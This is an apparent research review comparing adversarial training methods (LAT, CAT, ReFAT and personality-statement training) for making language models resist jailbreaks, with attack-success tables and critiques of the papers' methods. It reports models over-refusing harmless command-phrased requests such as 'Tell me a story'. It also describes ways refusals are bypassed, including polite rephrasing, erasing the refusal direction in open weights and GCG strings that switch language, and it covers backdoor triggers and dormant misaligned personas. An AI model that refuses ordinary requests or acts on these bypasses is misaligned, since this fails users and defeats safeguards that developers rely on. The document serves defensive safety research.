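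While chatting with the trained models, Xhonneux and colleagues also noticed that the models tended to refuse requests phrased as commands, harmful or not, and to accept the same requests when they began with "Could you please". The HarmBench model trained against GCG had the same fault and refused "Tell me a story". Polite rephrasing is about the simplest unseen attack. The harmful prompts in the training data are mostly commands such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions", and the models had apparently learned to recognise that sentence pattern along with the harm.

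### The data each method needs

The figures below for targeted LAT come from Merzouk and colleagues, and those for CAT come from Le and colleagues. Le and colleagues report training times of 45 to 90 minutes for LAT and 5 to 11 hours for CAT. The last row describes a later method, refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), which *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) proposed as an alternative that needs less compute.

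| Method | Harmful prompts | Benign prompts | Harmful answers needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targeted LAT | 4,947 | 165,297 | Yes |
| CAT | 500 | 200,000 | Yes |
| ReFAT | 5,000 | 5,150 | No |

Most of the data for LAT and CAT is benign, and is included to repair the damage that the adversarial part does to ordinary performance. Developers can either fine-tune the model on good answers to the benign prompts or penalise it for giving different probabilities from the starting model on those prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the penalty generally worked better, and suggest that it helps most when the benign answers are worse than those the model already gives.

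The large benign sets are convenient existing collections, and nobody has shown that LAT needs so many examples. ReFAT worked with 5,150. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried a version of CAT with no benign data. Its loss stops rewarding the model once the model's preference for the refusal exceeds the starting model's by a set margin, which removes the incentive to refuse everything. This version lost no more than CAT did on general benchmarks, and the Phi-3-mini trained with it resisted every attack tried.

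A large benign set does not guarantee a useful model either. Merzouk and colleagues fine-tuned on benign data after every LAT step, but utility still began to fall and they had to stop early. As a result, their LAT models are easier to attack than those in the original paper. Le and colleagues' LAT version of Llama 3 scored 45.8% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, compared with 75.4% for the starting model.

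How to read comparisons with LPA depends on where the harmful prompts came from. Merzouk and colleagues state that LAT trained on thousands of prompts from HarmBench, which is also their test set, and they treat this as an advantage for LAT. But HarmBench has only 510 behaviours, too few to account for 4,947 distinct requests, and Sheshadri and colleagues built their own set from AdvBench. If Merzouk and colleagues reused that set, LAT's advantage on the test was smaller than they suggest.

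### Attacks nobody has written down

LAT may defend against unseen attacks because every jailbreak has to work through the model's activations. There are endless ways to word a prompt, but perhaps only a few ways to change the activations so that the model complies. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes the hope that disturbing the more abstract features in the middle layers will expose a failure without the input that triggers it. If the model learns to refuse despite an internal change, it should also refuse every prompt that produces that change, including prompts nobody has thought of.

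Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments with trojans support this. They used five models that other researchers had trained to answer harmfully when a prompt contained a secret keyword. They then tried to remove this behaviour without showing the models the keyword. Preference training alone mostly failed, but the same training with targeted LAT succeeded in all five models. However, the researchers knew roughly what the harmful answers looked like, and LAT's search used examples of harmful text.

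Yu and colleagues looked for the shared internal change directly. They averaged a model's activations over 500 harmful prompts and over 500 harmless ones, and took the difference as the refusal direction. Successful jailbreaks from GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human writers all moved the activations against this direction, so the model represented harmful prompts more like harmless ones. When the researchers reset the activations along the refusal direction to their usual value for harmful prompts, the attacks almost stopped working. This is good evidence that four quite different attack families rely on much the same weakness.

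But the disturbances that LAT finds and trains against need not match the ones that real prompts cause. Casper and colleagues point out that no input can produce some of the activations that LAT visits. They reduce this problem, but don't remove it, by keeping each disturbed activation within the range seen in the current batch. In the two-number example, suppose real prompts can change only the first number. The worst real disturbance of length 3 is then (−3, 0), which leaves a probability of 0.50, so training against the 0.22 case prepares the model for something that can't happen. It is more dangerous for training to miss disturbances that real prompts can cause. A real prompt might lower the first number by 5, which reduces the probability to 0.12 and is beyond anything the training covered. Jailbreaks that rewrite the whole prompt or add new text need not keep the activations within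 ε of the original ones.

The search can also miss the worst disturbance within its limit. In the toy case the score is a simple sum, so PGD always finds the worst direction. In a deep network, PGD may stop at a disturbance that is worse than similar ones but not the worst overall.

Yu and colleagues' comparison on Llama-3-8B suggests that such gaps exist. ReFAT erases the refusal direction during training instead of searching for a disturbance. The last column gives the ASR when the researchers erase that direction while the model answers harmful prompts.

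| Training | Direct request | GCG | PAIR | Refusal direction erased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 10.4% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% |
| Refusal training | 4.9% | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% |
| CAT | 7.4% | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% |
| Targeted LAT | 3.3% | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% |
| ReFAT | 7.6% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% |

The LAT model is the one that Sheshadri and colleagues released, so its training data differ from those of the other models. It resists GCG best, but it does hardly better than the starting model when someone erases the refusal direction, even though LAT trains models to withstand changes to their activations. One likely reason is that the erasure acts on every layer with no limit on its size, while LAT disturbed only a few layers within a fixed limit. Anyone who downloads an open model can erase the direction, though a user who can only type prompts can't.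 The weakness may also help explain the LAT model's ASR of 20.7% under PAIR, since PAIR pushes activations in the same direction as the erasure does.

ReFAT's low figure in the last column is unsurprising, because ReFAT trains the model on exactly that change. Yu and colleagues argue that erasing the refusal direction is close to the worst possible disturbance, but they compared it with only 99 random directions. Most random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have very little effect, so outranking them is weak evidence. Some GCG strings still succeeded against ReFAT by getting the model to answer in Italian or in slang, which are far from the standard English prompts used to define the refusal direction.

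A developer can try to close such gaps by disturbing other layers or raising ε, but has little theory for choosing either. Casper and colleagues found LAT sensitive to the choice of layer and could not find a principled way to set the size of the disturbance. In Xhonneux and colleagues' experiments, larger limits made models more robust but less useful. Developers usually try several values and keep the one that works best. If they judge that by the ASR under GCG, GCG no longer counts as an unseen attack.

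## Training on personality statements instead of harmful prompts

LAT often works better when its search has a target. In refusal training, that target is a harmful answer, so the developer needs one for every harmful prompt. LPA also uses a target but needs no harmful data. The model reads a statement from a personality questionnaire and answers that it agrees or disagrees. One answer is right, so the search can aim for the other.

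A developer who wants to apply LPA would do the following:

1. Take short statements about personality from a public collection, keeping to traits that go with considerate and reliable behaviour.
2. Pair each statement with the right answer, which is "I agree with this statement" for a desirable trait and "I do not agree with this statement" for an undesirable one.
3. Put a system prompt (a standing instruction that the model reads first) in front of each statement, telling the model to treat the task as a self-assessment.
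4. Run LAT. The search looks for disturbances that make the model give the wrong answer, and the weight updates teach it to give the right one anyway.
5. Test the model's ordinary abilities during training and stop before they decline.

### The statements and their answers

The statements come from the International Personality Item Pool, a website with over 3,000 statements for building questionnaires. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg wrote most of them. They are in the public domain, so anyone can copy or edit them without permission or payment. Both LPA papers select statements using the Big Five model, which describes personality by five broad traits, and both use three of the five: agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability. Merzouk and colleagues picked these three because earlier research links them with safe and considerate behaviour.

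The answers need very little human labelling. The model should agree with "I love to help others", which expresses agreeableness, and disagree with "I insult people", which expresses the opposite. Labelling these statements is much easier than judging which of two answers is less harmful, which the annotators for *BeaverTails* often disagreed about.

Merzouk and colleagues describe the statements as harm-agnostic. None is a harmful prompt, but some are fairly close to the subject of harm. In their published examples, the model denies that it takes advantage of others or gets back at them, and agrees that the law should be strictly enforced. A model that learns to reject such behaviour more firmly might well become less willing to help a fraudster. Another statement on the list, "I leave my belongings around", has a much less obvious connection to refusing harmful requests.

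Both papers use 66 statements for training, but the sets differ. Le and colleagues use 45 positive statements about the three Big Five traits and 21 negative ones about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), hallucination (making things up) and malice. Personality questionnaires for people don't normally ask about hallucination in this sense, so they presumably wrote or adapted some of the negative statements themselves. Merzouk and colleagues use only negative statements, all about the three Big Five traits, because adding positive ones made the model lose more utility.

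It is hard to tell from the July paper exactly which 66 statements its main run used. That run used only negative statements, which call for disagreement, but the appendix lists a mixed set of 38 negative statements and 28 that call for agreement. The mixed set belongs to an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method to see how much it matters. Merzouk and colleagues describe it as the same size as the main set, which implies that the main run used 66 negative statements and that the appendix omits at least 28 of them. Anyone who wants to repeat the main run exactly should first confirm the list in the researchers' code.

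### The system prompt

The system prompt in the May paper is much like the instructions on a psychologist's form. The model is told to say whether each statement applies to it as it is now, not as it would like to be, and is advised that its first instinct is usually best. Unlike an ordinary questionnaire, the prompt ends by allowing the model to reply "I'm sorry, I cannot comply with that request" if a question conflicts with its values.

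A standard refusal therefore precedes every training statement. Its effect may be small, because the right answer is always to agree or disagree, and training never rewards the model for writing the refusal. But the refusal probably primes the model's existing refusal behaviour while LAT is changing the weights. A training run without it would show whether it matters.

Le and colleagues also used a system prompt labelled "simple" in their main Llama 2 run. A second Llama 2 run, with much lower ASRs, used the LAT baseline's prompt, which tells the model to avoid "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal content". That run doesn't fit the paper's subtitle, "Improving Harmlessness without Mentioning Harms".

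At test time, Merzouk and colleagues replaced the questionnaire prompt with the single line "You are a helpful assistant." LPA's effects on their model persisted without the self-assessment instructions.

### One training step in detail

Take the statement "I insult people". Disagreeing is the right answer c, and agreeing is the wrong answer r. As in targeted LAT, the search looks for a disturbance that makes r likely and c unlikely. The weight update then keeps this disturbance in place and minimises

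−log P(c) − log(1 − P(r)).

Suppose the undisturbed model disagrees with probability 0.98 and agrees with probability 0.02. This loss is then −2 log 0.98, or about 0.04, so ordinary fine-tuning would have almost nothing to correct. If the search finds a disturbance that lowers the probability of disagreeing to 0.2 and raises that of agreeing to 0.8, the loss becomes about 3.2, roughly 80 times as large. A chat model that already describes itself as kind can still learn from statements about kindness, because the search creates mistakes that the model doesn't make on its own.

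The July paper gives these settings for Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Setting | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Weights trained | A LoRA adapter of rank 64 |
| Places disturbed | Input embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 |
| Limit on the disturbance (ε) | 6 |
| One step | 16 search iterations, then 4 weight updates, on the same batch |
| Length of training | 30 steps |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model by training relatively few parameters. It leaves an original weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction BA, so that the model computes with W + BA. At rank 64, B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, B and A together contain 524,288 numbers, about 3% as many as W. Merzouk and colleagues add such corrections to the matrices in the model's attention layers and to two of the matrices in each feed-forward layer.

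Thirty steps involve 480 search iterations and 120 weight updates, which take minutes on a single GPU. Le and colleagues trained Llama 3 for 11 steps and Llama 2 for 15, and report a training time of 5 to 10 minutes.

Stopping at the right time matters more in the July version of LPA than in the older methods. LAT and CAT usually include harmless data to protect the model's ordinary abilities. The July version of LPA has no such protection, so only the small number of updates limits the damage. Merzouk and colleagues stopped at step 30 because Qwen3-8B began to lose utility after that.

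### Why a questionnaire might change refusals

Le and colleagues base LPA on simulator theory, which treats a language model as a mixture of personas. In its simplest form,

P(answer | prompt) = Σₖ wₖ(prompt) · Pₖ(answer | prompt),

where Pₖ gives the answers typical of persona k and wₖ is the weight that the prompt gives to that persona. Imagine a model with only two personas. The considerate one has a weight of 0.97 and never gives harmful help, while the malicious one has a weight of 0.03 and always does. The ASR for direct requests is then 3%. A jailbreak that raises the malicious persona's weight to 0.3 also raises the ASR to 30%. Ordinary fine-tuning can lower the weight on normal prompts, but a jailbreak may raise it again. By disturbing the activations during training, LPA is supposed to make the considerate persona's weight hard to change.

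In the July paper, Merzouk and colleagues suggest that a model's activations for personality and for avoiding harm share a structure, a hypothesis that doesn't depend on personas. If they are right, training the model to stay consistent on personality statements would also limit the activation changes that jailbreaks rely on.

A third explanation is that the model may learn to disagree with whatever it reads, which is the right answer to every example when all 66 statements are negative. This habit would also reduce the ASR, because "I do not agree with this statement" is similar to "I can't help with that." It would be a version of the shortcut in the two-number example, where adding the same amount to every score made the model refuse harmless prompts too. The May paper's mixed set makes this explanation less likely, since a model that always disagreed would get 45 of the 66 statements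 wrong, but a low ASR is compatible with all three explanations.

### Results on Llama 3 and Llama 2

Le and colleagues tested their models with direct requests and five jailbreak methods from HarmBench. They trained a balanced version of each model, intended to keep its utility, and an "overfit" version, tuned for the lowest attack success rate (ASR), which lost more utility. All figures are ASRs.

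| Model and training | Direct | GCG | AutoDAN | AutoPrompt | PAIR | TAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, starting model | 17% | 27% | 12% | 18% | 25% | 26% |
| Llama 3, LAT | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| Llama 3, CAT | 1% | 1% | 0% | 3% | 26% | 19% |
| Llama 3, LPA balanced | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 6% |
| Llama 3, LPA overfit | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Llama 2, starting model | 3% | 40% | 7% | 17% | 15% | 21% |
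| Llama 2, LAT | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Llama 2, CAT | 9% | 16% | 5% | 14% | 37% | 34% |
| Llama 2, LPA balanced | 3% | 34% | 6% | 12% | 11% | 20% |
| Llama 2, LPA overfit | 0% | 16% | 1% | 7% | 6% | 15% |

On Llama 3, balanced LPA reduces the ASR by at least 70% under every attack, including attacks as different as GCG's gibberish strings and PAIR's fluent rewording. LAT does as well or better in every column, with its biggest lead on direct requests. LPA's results are still impressive, because LAT trained the model on thousands of refusals of harmful prompts, whereas LPA trained it only to agree or disagree with remarks about personality.

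Oddly, asking the balanced Llama 3 model directly for a harmful answer works more often than using GCG. An attacker can always leave out the added string, so the zero in the GCG column doesn't mean the model is safe from an attacker who knows about GCG. The model may have become more likely to refuse prompts that contain strange text, or it may fail to give a usable answer to them. Le and colleagues checked for one such failure, rejecting settings where at least 2% of the outputs on a set of 100 questions got stuck in a loop. AutoDAN was also less successful than direct requests on the starting model, so LPA is not the only possible cause of such a pattern.

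CAT looks weak against PAIR and TAP in this table, but it did better against PAIR in Yu and colleagues' tests on Llama 3, where it reduced the ASR from 29.9% to 16.1%. Here, the ASR rose from 25% to 26%. LAT's ASR under PAIR differs even more, at 2% here and 20.7% in Yu and colleagues' tests. Comparisons within the table are much more reliable than comparisons with other papers, but LPA's lead over CAT under PAIR might be smaller with a better-trained CAT model.

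On Llama 2, balanced LPA barely helps. The ASR falls from 40% to 34% under GCG and from 21% to 20% under TAP, and stays at 3% for direct requests. Even with 200 prompts per attack, a difference of six percentage points could easily be due to chance. The abstract's claim of ASRs comparable to those of methods with far more data doesn't hold here, at least for LAT, which brought every attack to 1% or less. (LAT also left Llama 2 barely usable on harmless prompts, so few developers would want that model either.)

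The overfit version of Llama 2 has lower ASRs than the balanced version, but the two differ in more than the amount of training. The overfit version was trained for 17 steps instead of 15, with the system prompt that mentions harmful content, and on another dataset, which the paper identifies only as D16. Any of these differences could explain the lower ASRs.

It is also unclear why Le and colleagues chose their balanced Llama 2 model. They say that they took the model with the lowest ASR among those that lost at most 2% on MMLU. The overfit model's MMLU score fell only from 46.4% to 46.3%, and its ASR was lower than the balanced model's in all six columns of the table, so by that rule they should have chosen it. They may have rejected it because its score on HarmBench's harmless prompts fell from 78% to 60%, a drop that MMLU did not reflect.

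It is not clear why LPA works so much better on Llama 3, and two models are too few to tell. The balanced Llama 2 run didn't use the questionnaire prompt, which may be part of the reason, although the researchers tried many combinations and presumably would have chosen that prompt if it had worked better. Llama 2's descriptions of its own character might also be less closely connected to whether it refuses harmful requests.

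### Qwen3-8B and the second look at Llama 3

Four researchers worked on both papers, so the two are not independent tests of LPA. But the papers differ enough to show whether the effect depends on one particular recipe.

| | Le and colleagues, May 2026 | Merzouk and colleagues, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B | Mainly Qwen3-8B, also Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B |
| Statements | 45 positive, 21 negative | Negative only |
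| Steps in the main runs | 11 and 15 | 30 |
| Methods for comparison | LAT and CAT | LAT |
| Settings | Searched separately for each model | Tuned on Qwen3-8B, then reused |

On Qwen3-8B, Merzouk and colleagues report average ASRs at or near zero across eight training runs, for direct requests and the same five jailbreak methods. The repeated runs improve on the May paper, which gives a single figure for each attack, and make it unlikely that the main result came from one lucky run. The July paper also reports that LPA brought the ASR close to zero in far fewer steps than LAT.

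In one published example, an attacker asks how to obtain the ingredients for fentanyl without a licence. The starting model and the LAT model both begin to explain the synthesis, and the LAT model adds that its answer is for educational purposes only. The LPA model refuses. This illustrates a failure that LPA can prevent, but the average over many prompts is better evidence.

The July paper concludes that LPA is at least as robust as LAT on Qwen3-8B, but in the May paper's table, LAT is slightly more robust than balanced LPA on Llama 3 and far more robust on Llama 2. Much of this disagreement may come from the choice of when to stop training. In the July paper, Merzouk and colleagues compare each method at its most robust point before utility suffers, which can exclude later LAT checkpoints with lower ASR but less utility. The May paper set no such limit for LAT, which reached very low ASRs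 but greatly reduced the model's other abilities.

Comparing the methods at equal utility makes sense for a developer who won't accept any loss of ability. A developer who puts safety first would also want to see LAT's later checkpoints and how much ability each one loses. The July result means that LPA gives more protection before the model starts to lose ability. It doesn't show the lowest ASR that either method can reach.

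For Llama 3, the July paper reports that LPA has a higher ASR than LAT on direct requests and about the same on jailbreaks, which agrees well with the May table. Merzouk and colleagues used only negative statements and kept their Qwen3-8B settings unchanged, so LPA on Llama 3 doesn't appear to need one exact set of statements or a long search for settings. They also tried the same settings on Mistral-7B.

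### How much data LPA saves

The headline ratios of 75 in the July paper and over 1,000 in the May paper differ because only the May paper counts harmless examples. Merzouk and colleagues get theirs by dividing LAT's 4,947 harmful prompts by 66. With LAT's 165,297 harmless prompts included, the calculation is

(4,947 + 165,297) / 66 ≈ 2,580.

Le and colleagues' rounded counts for LAT give a ratio of about 2,340, so "more than 1,000" is conservative. The table below shows both ways of counting for three methods, with the ReFAT counts taken from Yu and colleagues.

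| Method | Harmful prompts per LPA statement | All examples per LPA statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targeted LAT | 75 | 2,580 |
| CAT | 8 | 3,038 |
| ReFAT | 76 | 154 |

Neither ratio is ideal. The ratio of 75 compares harmful prompts with personality statements, which are different things. The drop in harmful prompts from 4,947 to zero in this stage of training is more relevant to someone who wants to avoid handling harmful material. The ratio of 2,580 comes mostly from using fewer harmless prompts, which are easy to obtain. It also depends heavily on the comparison with LAT, since ReFAT needs far fewer harmless prompts and one version of CAT needs none.

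LPA's training set is closer still in size to small selected sets. Han and colleagues' consistency training used 100 harmful prompts, only about one and a half times LPA's 66 statements. LPA's advantage over that method is the kind of data it needs. Its statements are free, safe to read and already sorted by trait, while consistency training needs a successful jailbreak for most of its prompts.

LPA also saves training time, but the saving is smaller. By Le and colleagues' figures, LAT takes about 9 times as long to train as LPA, and CAT about 60 times as long. These times don't include the search for good settings, which requires training and testing many models.

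### Harmful prompts in the choice of settings

Le and colleagues never trained the model on harmful prompts, but they used its responses to harmful prompts to choose its settings. They ran a grid search over many combinations of settings and kept the model with the lowest ASR within their limits on lost utility. They don't say whether they used separate prompts for the search and the final test, or which attacks they included when measuring ASR for the search.

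The May paper's results are consistent with a search that included all the HarmBench attacks or one that included only direct requests. If the search included only direct requests, the five jailbreak methods still count as unseen attacks, but if it included all the HarmBench attacks, none of them is strictly unseen.

Choosing the best of many models makes the chosen model's score look better than it would be on new prompts. This effect is probably too small to explain the fall from 27% to 0% under GCG on Llama 3, but it could easily account for the difference between 3% and 6% under TAP. Trying many combinations also doesn't guarantee a low ASR, since the search on Llama 2 produced a balanced model that hardly improved.

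The July paper is also exposed to this problem, but less so. Merzouk and colleagues tuned their settings on Qwen3-8B but don't say which measure they used. They stopped training when utility fell, which a developer could do without any harmful prompts. But they also compared sets of statements by their ASR on direct requests from HarmBench, and they describe the advantage of negative statements as unexpected. This suggests that they chose to use only negative statements after seeing the results on harmful prompts.

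Their Llama 3 result is the best evidence that LPA doesn't depend on this kind of tuning, because the settings came from another model. But the group had already tried LPA on Llama 3 for the May paper and knew it could work there. A stricter test would fix the statements, settings and stopping rule in advance, then apply them to a model the group had never used.

A developer who adopts LPA can avoid the ambiguity with little extra work by choosing the settings using only direct requests and GCG on the 100 behaviours that HarmBench sets aside for development. PAIR and TAP, run on the other 410 behaviours, would then still be unseen attacks in the final test.

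## Finding out which ingredient does the work

LPA could lower the ASR through the personality traits in its statements, through the perturbations that LAT adds, or by strengthening refusals that the model learned earlier. Both LPA papers report ablations that can help separate these explanations, but the results can only be interpreted alongside how much ability each model lost.

### Reversing the answers on Llama 3

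Le and colleagues trained Llama 3 on their usual statements but reversed every answer, so the model learned to agree with statements about malice and disagree with statements about cooperation. If LAT alone protected the model, the reversed version should resist jailbreaks about as well as the ordinary one.

| Llama 3 | GCG | AutoDAN | AutoPrompt | PAIR | TAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
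| Starting model | 27% | 12% | 18% | 25% | 26% |
| LPA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 6% |
| LPA with reversed answers | 20% | 14% | 19% | 3% | 38% |

Le and colleagues conclude that reversal makes the model less robust than the starting model on most attacks. The individual results support a weaker conclusion, because only the increase under TAP is large. The increases under AutoDAN and AutoPrompt are two points and one point, which could easily be chance, and under GCG the reversed model did somewhat better than the starting model. Under PAIR it apparently did as well as ordinary LPA. That is hard to reconcile with the 38% under TAP, since both attacks use a second model to reword the request, so the PAIR figure needs checking before anyone relies on it.

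Even so, reversal removes most of the protection against four of the five attacks. So on Llama 3, LAT on personality statements isn't enough without the right answers. General damage to the model probably doesn't explain the difference, because the two trained models lost fairly similar amounts on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality. The starting model scored 79.4%, the reversed model 75.5% and the LPA model 73.4%.

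The experiment is also evidence against the suspicion that LPA merely teaches a model to disagree. In this paper, ordinary LPA has the model disagree with 21 statements, and the reversed version has it disagree with 45. If practice in disagreeing were what made a model safer, the reversed model should have been the safer of the two, but it wasn't.

But reversing the answers doesn't show that these particular traits are necessary. The reversed model learned to describe itself as malicious, which could easily have cancelled out some other benefit of the training. Testing whether these traits are needed requires training a model on statements about a different subject.

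### Changing the statements on Qwen3-8B

Merzouk and colleagues ran that test, along with several others. Their "irrelevant" set contains statements about artistic interests, intellect and sociability. An "inverted" set pairs statements about the usual three traits with the wrong answers, and a "shuffled" set assigns the answers at random. They also trained on all 3,767 statements in the full item pool.

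All of these variants could eventually reach a low ASR on direct requests, but they lost much more utility than the main version, which used only negative statements. The researchers measured utility on Tiny MMLU, a shortened version of MMLU, when each version first reached an ASR of 5% or less. The main version kept at least 19% more utility than any other.

This differs from the May result, where the reversed model stayed easy to jailbreak, but the two experiments use different models and measure different things. Le and colleagues give one ASR per attack for one reversed model, while the July comparison tracks each variant until its ASR is low. Plausibly, a short training run with the wrong answers does little for safety, and a long enough run with almost any statements lowers the ASR by damaging the model. A model that can no longer answer multiple-choice questions will probably also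 struggle to write usable instructions for a crime.

A low ASR on its own is therefore weak evidence about whether the traits matter. The July ablations support the claim that, with relevant statements and consistent answers, the model becomes safer before it loses much ability. That is still useful, and it may be what a developer cares about.

The comparison uses only direct requests, so it doesn't establish how the irrelevant or shuffled variants would do against jailbreaks. The main version also has different answers from the inverted one and leaves out the positive statements. A cleaner control would keep the negative statements and teach the model to agree with them. Another control would have the model disagree with the same number of statements about, say, art. If that worked equally well, disagreement would look more important than personality.

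### The advantage of negative statements

Training on correctly labelled positive statements, either alone or mixed with negative ones, also worked less well than training on negative statements alone. It reached about the same ASR but reduced utility more. Merzouk and colleagues tried a mixed set of the same size as the main one, so the extra statements in the larger mixture can't be the whole reason.

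They tentatively suggest that rejecting an undesirable trait may require the model to suppress activity along one fairly narrow direction in its activations, whereas agreeing with a desirable trait may constrain many directions, including some that the model needs for ordinary tasks. They call this an interpretation, and no measurement of activations supports it yet.

The negative and positive sets each have a constant answer, disagreement for one and agreement for the other, so the model doesn't need to sort the statements in either. Because the positive set still reduced utility more, a constant answer alone doesn't seem to explain why the negative set is easy. The negative set's constant answer also resembles a refusal, which again raises the concern that LPA only teaches a habit of disagreeing.

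The positive-only result partly reduces that worry. A model trained only to agree still became less likely to give harmful answers, which is surprising if LPA works by training the model in something like refusal. But its utility also fell further, so damage to the model could explain the low ASR.

It is also unclear how general the advantage is. When Llama 3 was trained on the May paper's mixed set, its score fell only slightly on MMLU (from 63.0% to 61.4%) and on GSM8K (from 75.4% to 73.7%). Mixed sets evidently don't always cause a large loss of ability, so a developer using a new model would do well to try both kinds of training set.

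### The refusal sentence and the size of the disturbance

Merzouk and colleagues tested whether the refusal sentence in the questionnaire prompt matters by retraining Qwen3-8B without it and changing nothing else. The ASR on direct requests was 4%, which they describe as within the normal variation between runs, and utility did not drop. LPA therefore works without the sentence on this model, at least for direct requests.

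The effect of the adversarial part of the training is harder to isolate. Neither paper reports the obvious control, which is ordinary fine-tuning on the 66 statements with no disturbance. The nearest evidence comes from varying ε, the limit on the disturbance. The ASR fell steadily as ε rose to 1, with little further drop beyond that. This suggests that the disturbance contributes a good deal, because training with a very small ε is almost the same as ordinary fine-tuning.

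The main runs use ε = 6, far beyond the point where the gains level off. Merzouk and colleagues take this to mean that the method doesn't need a carefully tuned value, which helps to explain why the same setting carried over to other models. However, they report the sweep in terms of ASR, which is also low for a damaged model, so a developer choosing ε should plot utility as well.

The effect also depends on where the disturbance is applied. When the researchers disturbed one layer of Qwen3-8B at a time, ASR fell most for layers 8 to 16 and much less for the input embeddings and the final layers. The middle layers tend to represent more abstract features, so this fits the idea that LPA acts more on something like character than on particular words. But a general tendency to refuse could also reside in the middle layers, so the result doesn't identify which feature LPA acts on. The main configuration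 disturbs several places together because this reached a given ASR in fewer steps than disturbing any single layer.

### A model with weaker refusals

Llama 3 and Qwen3-8B had learned to refuse most harmful requests before LPA began, so LPA might only have made those refusals harder to bypass. Mistral-7B-Instruct is a better test because its ASR started at 79% for direct requests. No attack raised that by more than two points. Merzouk and colleagues applied LPA to it for eight steps.

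| Mistral-7B | Direct | GCG | AutoDAN | AutoPrompt | PAIR | TAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 79% | 78% | 81% | 74% | 73% | 68% |
| After LPA | 33% | 3% | 1% | 1% | 25% | 17% |

LPA can evidently do more than protect existing refusals against jailbreaks, because it also lowered the ASR for direct requests by 46 points, from about 79%. At least 46 of every 79 direct requests that the starting model would have fulfilled no longer got a harmful answer.

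That still leaves the bigger claim untested. The starting model already avoided a harmful answer to about a fifth of direct requests, so LPA could have amplified an existing tendency to refuse. Applying LPA to a base model, or to a chat model trained with no refusals, would settle the question. The ASR also doesn't distinguish refusals from other harmless replies. If the trained model answered a request for malware with "I do not agree with this statement", HarmBench would presumably count that as safe. Reading a sample of the replies would show how many are sensible refusals.

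Mistral kept most of its measured abilities. MMLU stayed at 61%, HellaSwag rose from 62% to 63%, and SciQ, a set of science questions, rose from 85% to 86%. Winogrande, where the model chooses between two readings of a sentence, rose from 15% to 21%. Random guessing would give 50%, so those scores are either on an unusual scale or reflect a formatting problem, and they mean little. The one clear loss was a fall from 68% to 59% on Lambada, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage. Lambada is the only one of the five tests that isn't multiple choice, so the other four may have missed some damage to the model's writing.

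Merzouk and colleagues trained Mistral for eight steps. They say that they reused the Qwen3-8B settings without adjusting the number of steps, but the Qwen3-8B run lasted 30 steps, and they don't explain why they chose eight. The settings therefore did not transfer between models quite as automatically as the paper suggests, although eight steps on 66 statements is still very little training for a change of this size. They did not train for longer, and regard the results as a lower bound on what LPA could achieve on Mistral.

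### Why plain requests beat optimised strings

After LPA, direct requests to Mistral succeeded about eleven times as often as requests with a GCG string. Llama 3 showed the same pattern, but with a smaller gap. Since an attacker can choose the plain request, the average reduction of 82% that Merzouk and colleagues report for Mistral overstates the protection. The best attack in the table had an ASR of 81% before training and 33% afterwards, a reduction of 59%.

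Neither paper explains the pattern, so the explanation here is inference. GCG strings made almost no difference to the starting model, which answered 78% of the requests with a string and 79% without one. After LPA, adding a string lowered the share of requests answered by 30 points. As on Llama 3, the trained model may be refusing unusual text or failing to respond properly to it. LPA trains a model to keep to one answer while its activations are in an unusual state, and an odd prompt may well put them in a similar state. The model could then refuse regardless of the request.

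AutoDAN's success rate also fell to 1%, even though its jailbreaks are readable text, so gibberish can't be the full explanation. But AutoDAN does surround the request with a long, conspicuous template. PAIR and TAP, which produce prompts closer to ordinary language, lost less of their effectiveness. This ranking is consistent with protection that grows as the prompt departs from a normal request, though six numbers from one model are weak evidence for a general rule.

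A simple test would be to add the GCG strings and AutoDAN templates to harmless questions, such as how to bake bread, and count how many the trained model answers. If it fails to answer those too, much of the drop in attack success reflects trouble with unusual input. If it answers them normally, the model is separating harmful requests from harmless ones even when the surrounding text is odd, which would be a much better result.

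### Training as a shift among personas

Le and colleagues explain LPA by treating the model as a mixture of personas whose weights depend on the prompt. One natural way to make this precise is Bayes' rule. With only a malicious and a considerate persona,

odds after the prompt = odds before × P(prompt | malicious) / P(prompt | considerate).

On this view, a jailbreak works because it is the kind of text that appears in conversations with a malicious character. In the earlier two-persona example, a jailbreak multiplied the malicious persona's odds by about 14, which raised its weight from 0.03 to 0.3. If training first cut the starting weight to 0.003, the same jailbreak would raise it only to about 0.04. The theory's main attraction is that a shift in character would therefore protect against every attack family at once, including those nobody has thought of.

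The simple version also fails to explain why, after LPA, Mistral's ASR is lower under jailbreaks than for direct requests. A jailbreak should always increase the malicious persona's weight relative to a plain request, so the ASR should be at least as high. Some other effect, such as the trouble with unusual text, must be contributing alongside any shift among personas.

Better evidence for the general idea comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow and apparently unrelated task makes a model behave badly across many situations. Merzouk and colleagues cite Betley and colleagues' demonstration of this in *Nature* and a paper by Wang and colleagues whose title, *Persona features control emergent misalignment*, summarises the persona explanation. If a little training can spread bad behaviour by changing what kind of character the model enacts, then a little training on good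 traits, as in LPA, might spread good behaviour in the same way.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a learned bad character could stay dormant on ordinary prompts and appear only with a particular trigger or a prompt that suited its disposition. This resembles jailbreaking and supports the view that prompts select among characters. It is also a reason for caution about LPA, because a model that describes itself as considerate under normal conditions may still have another character available.

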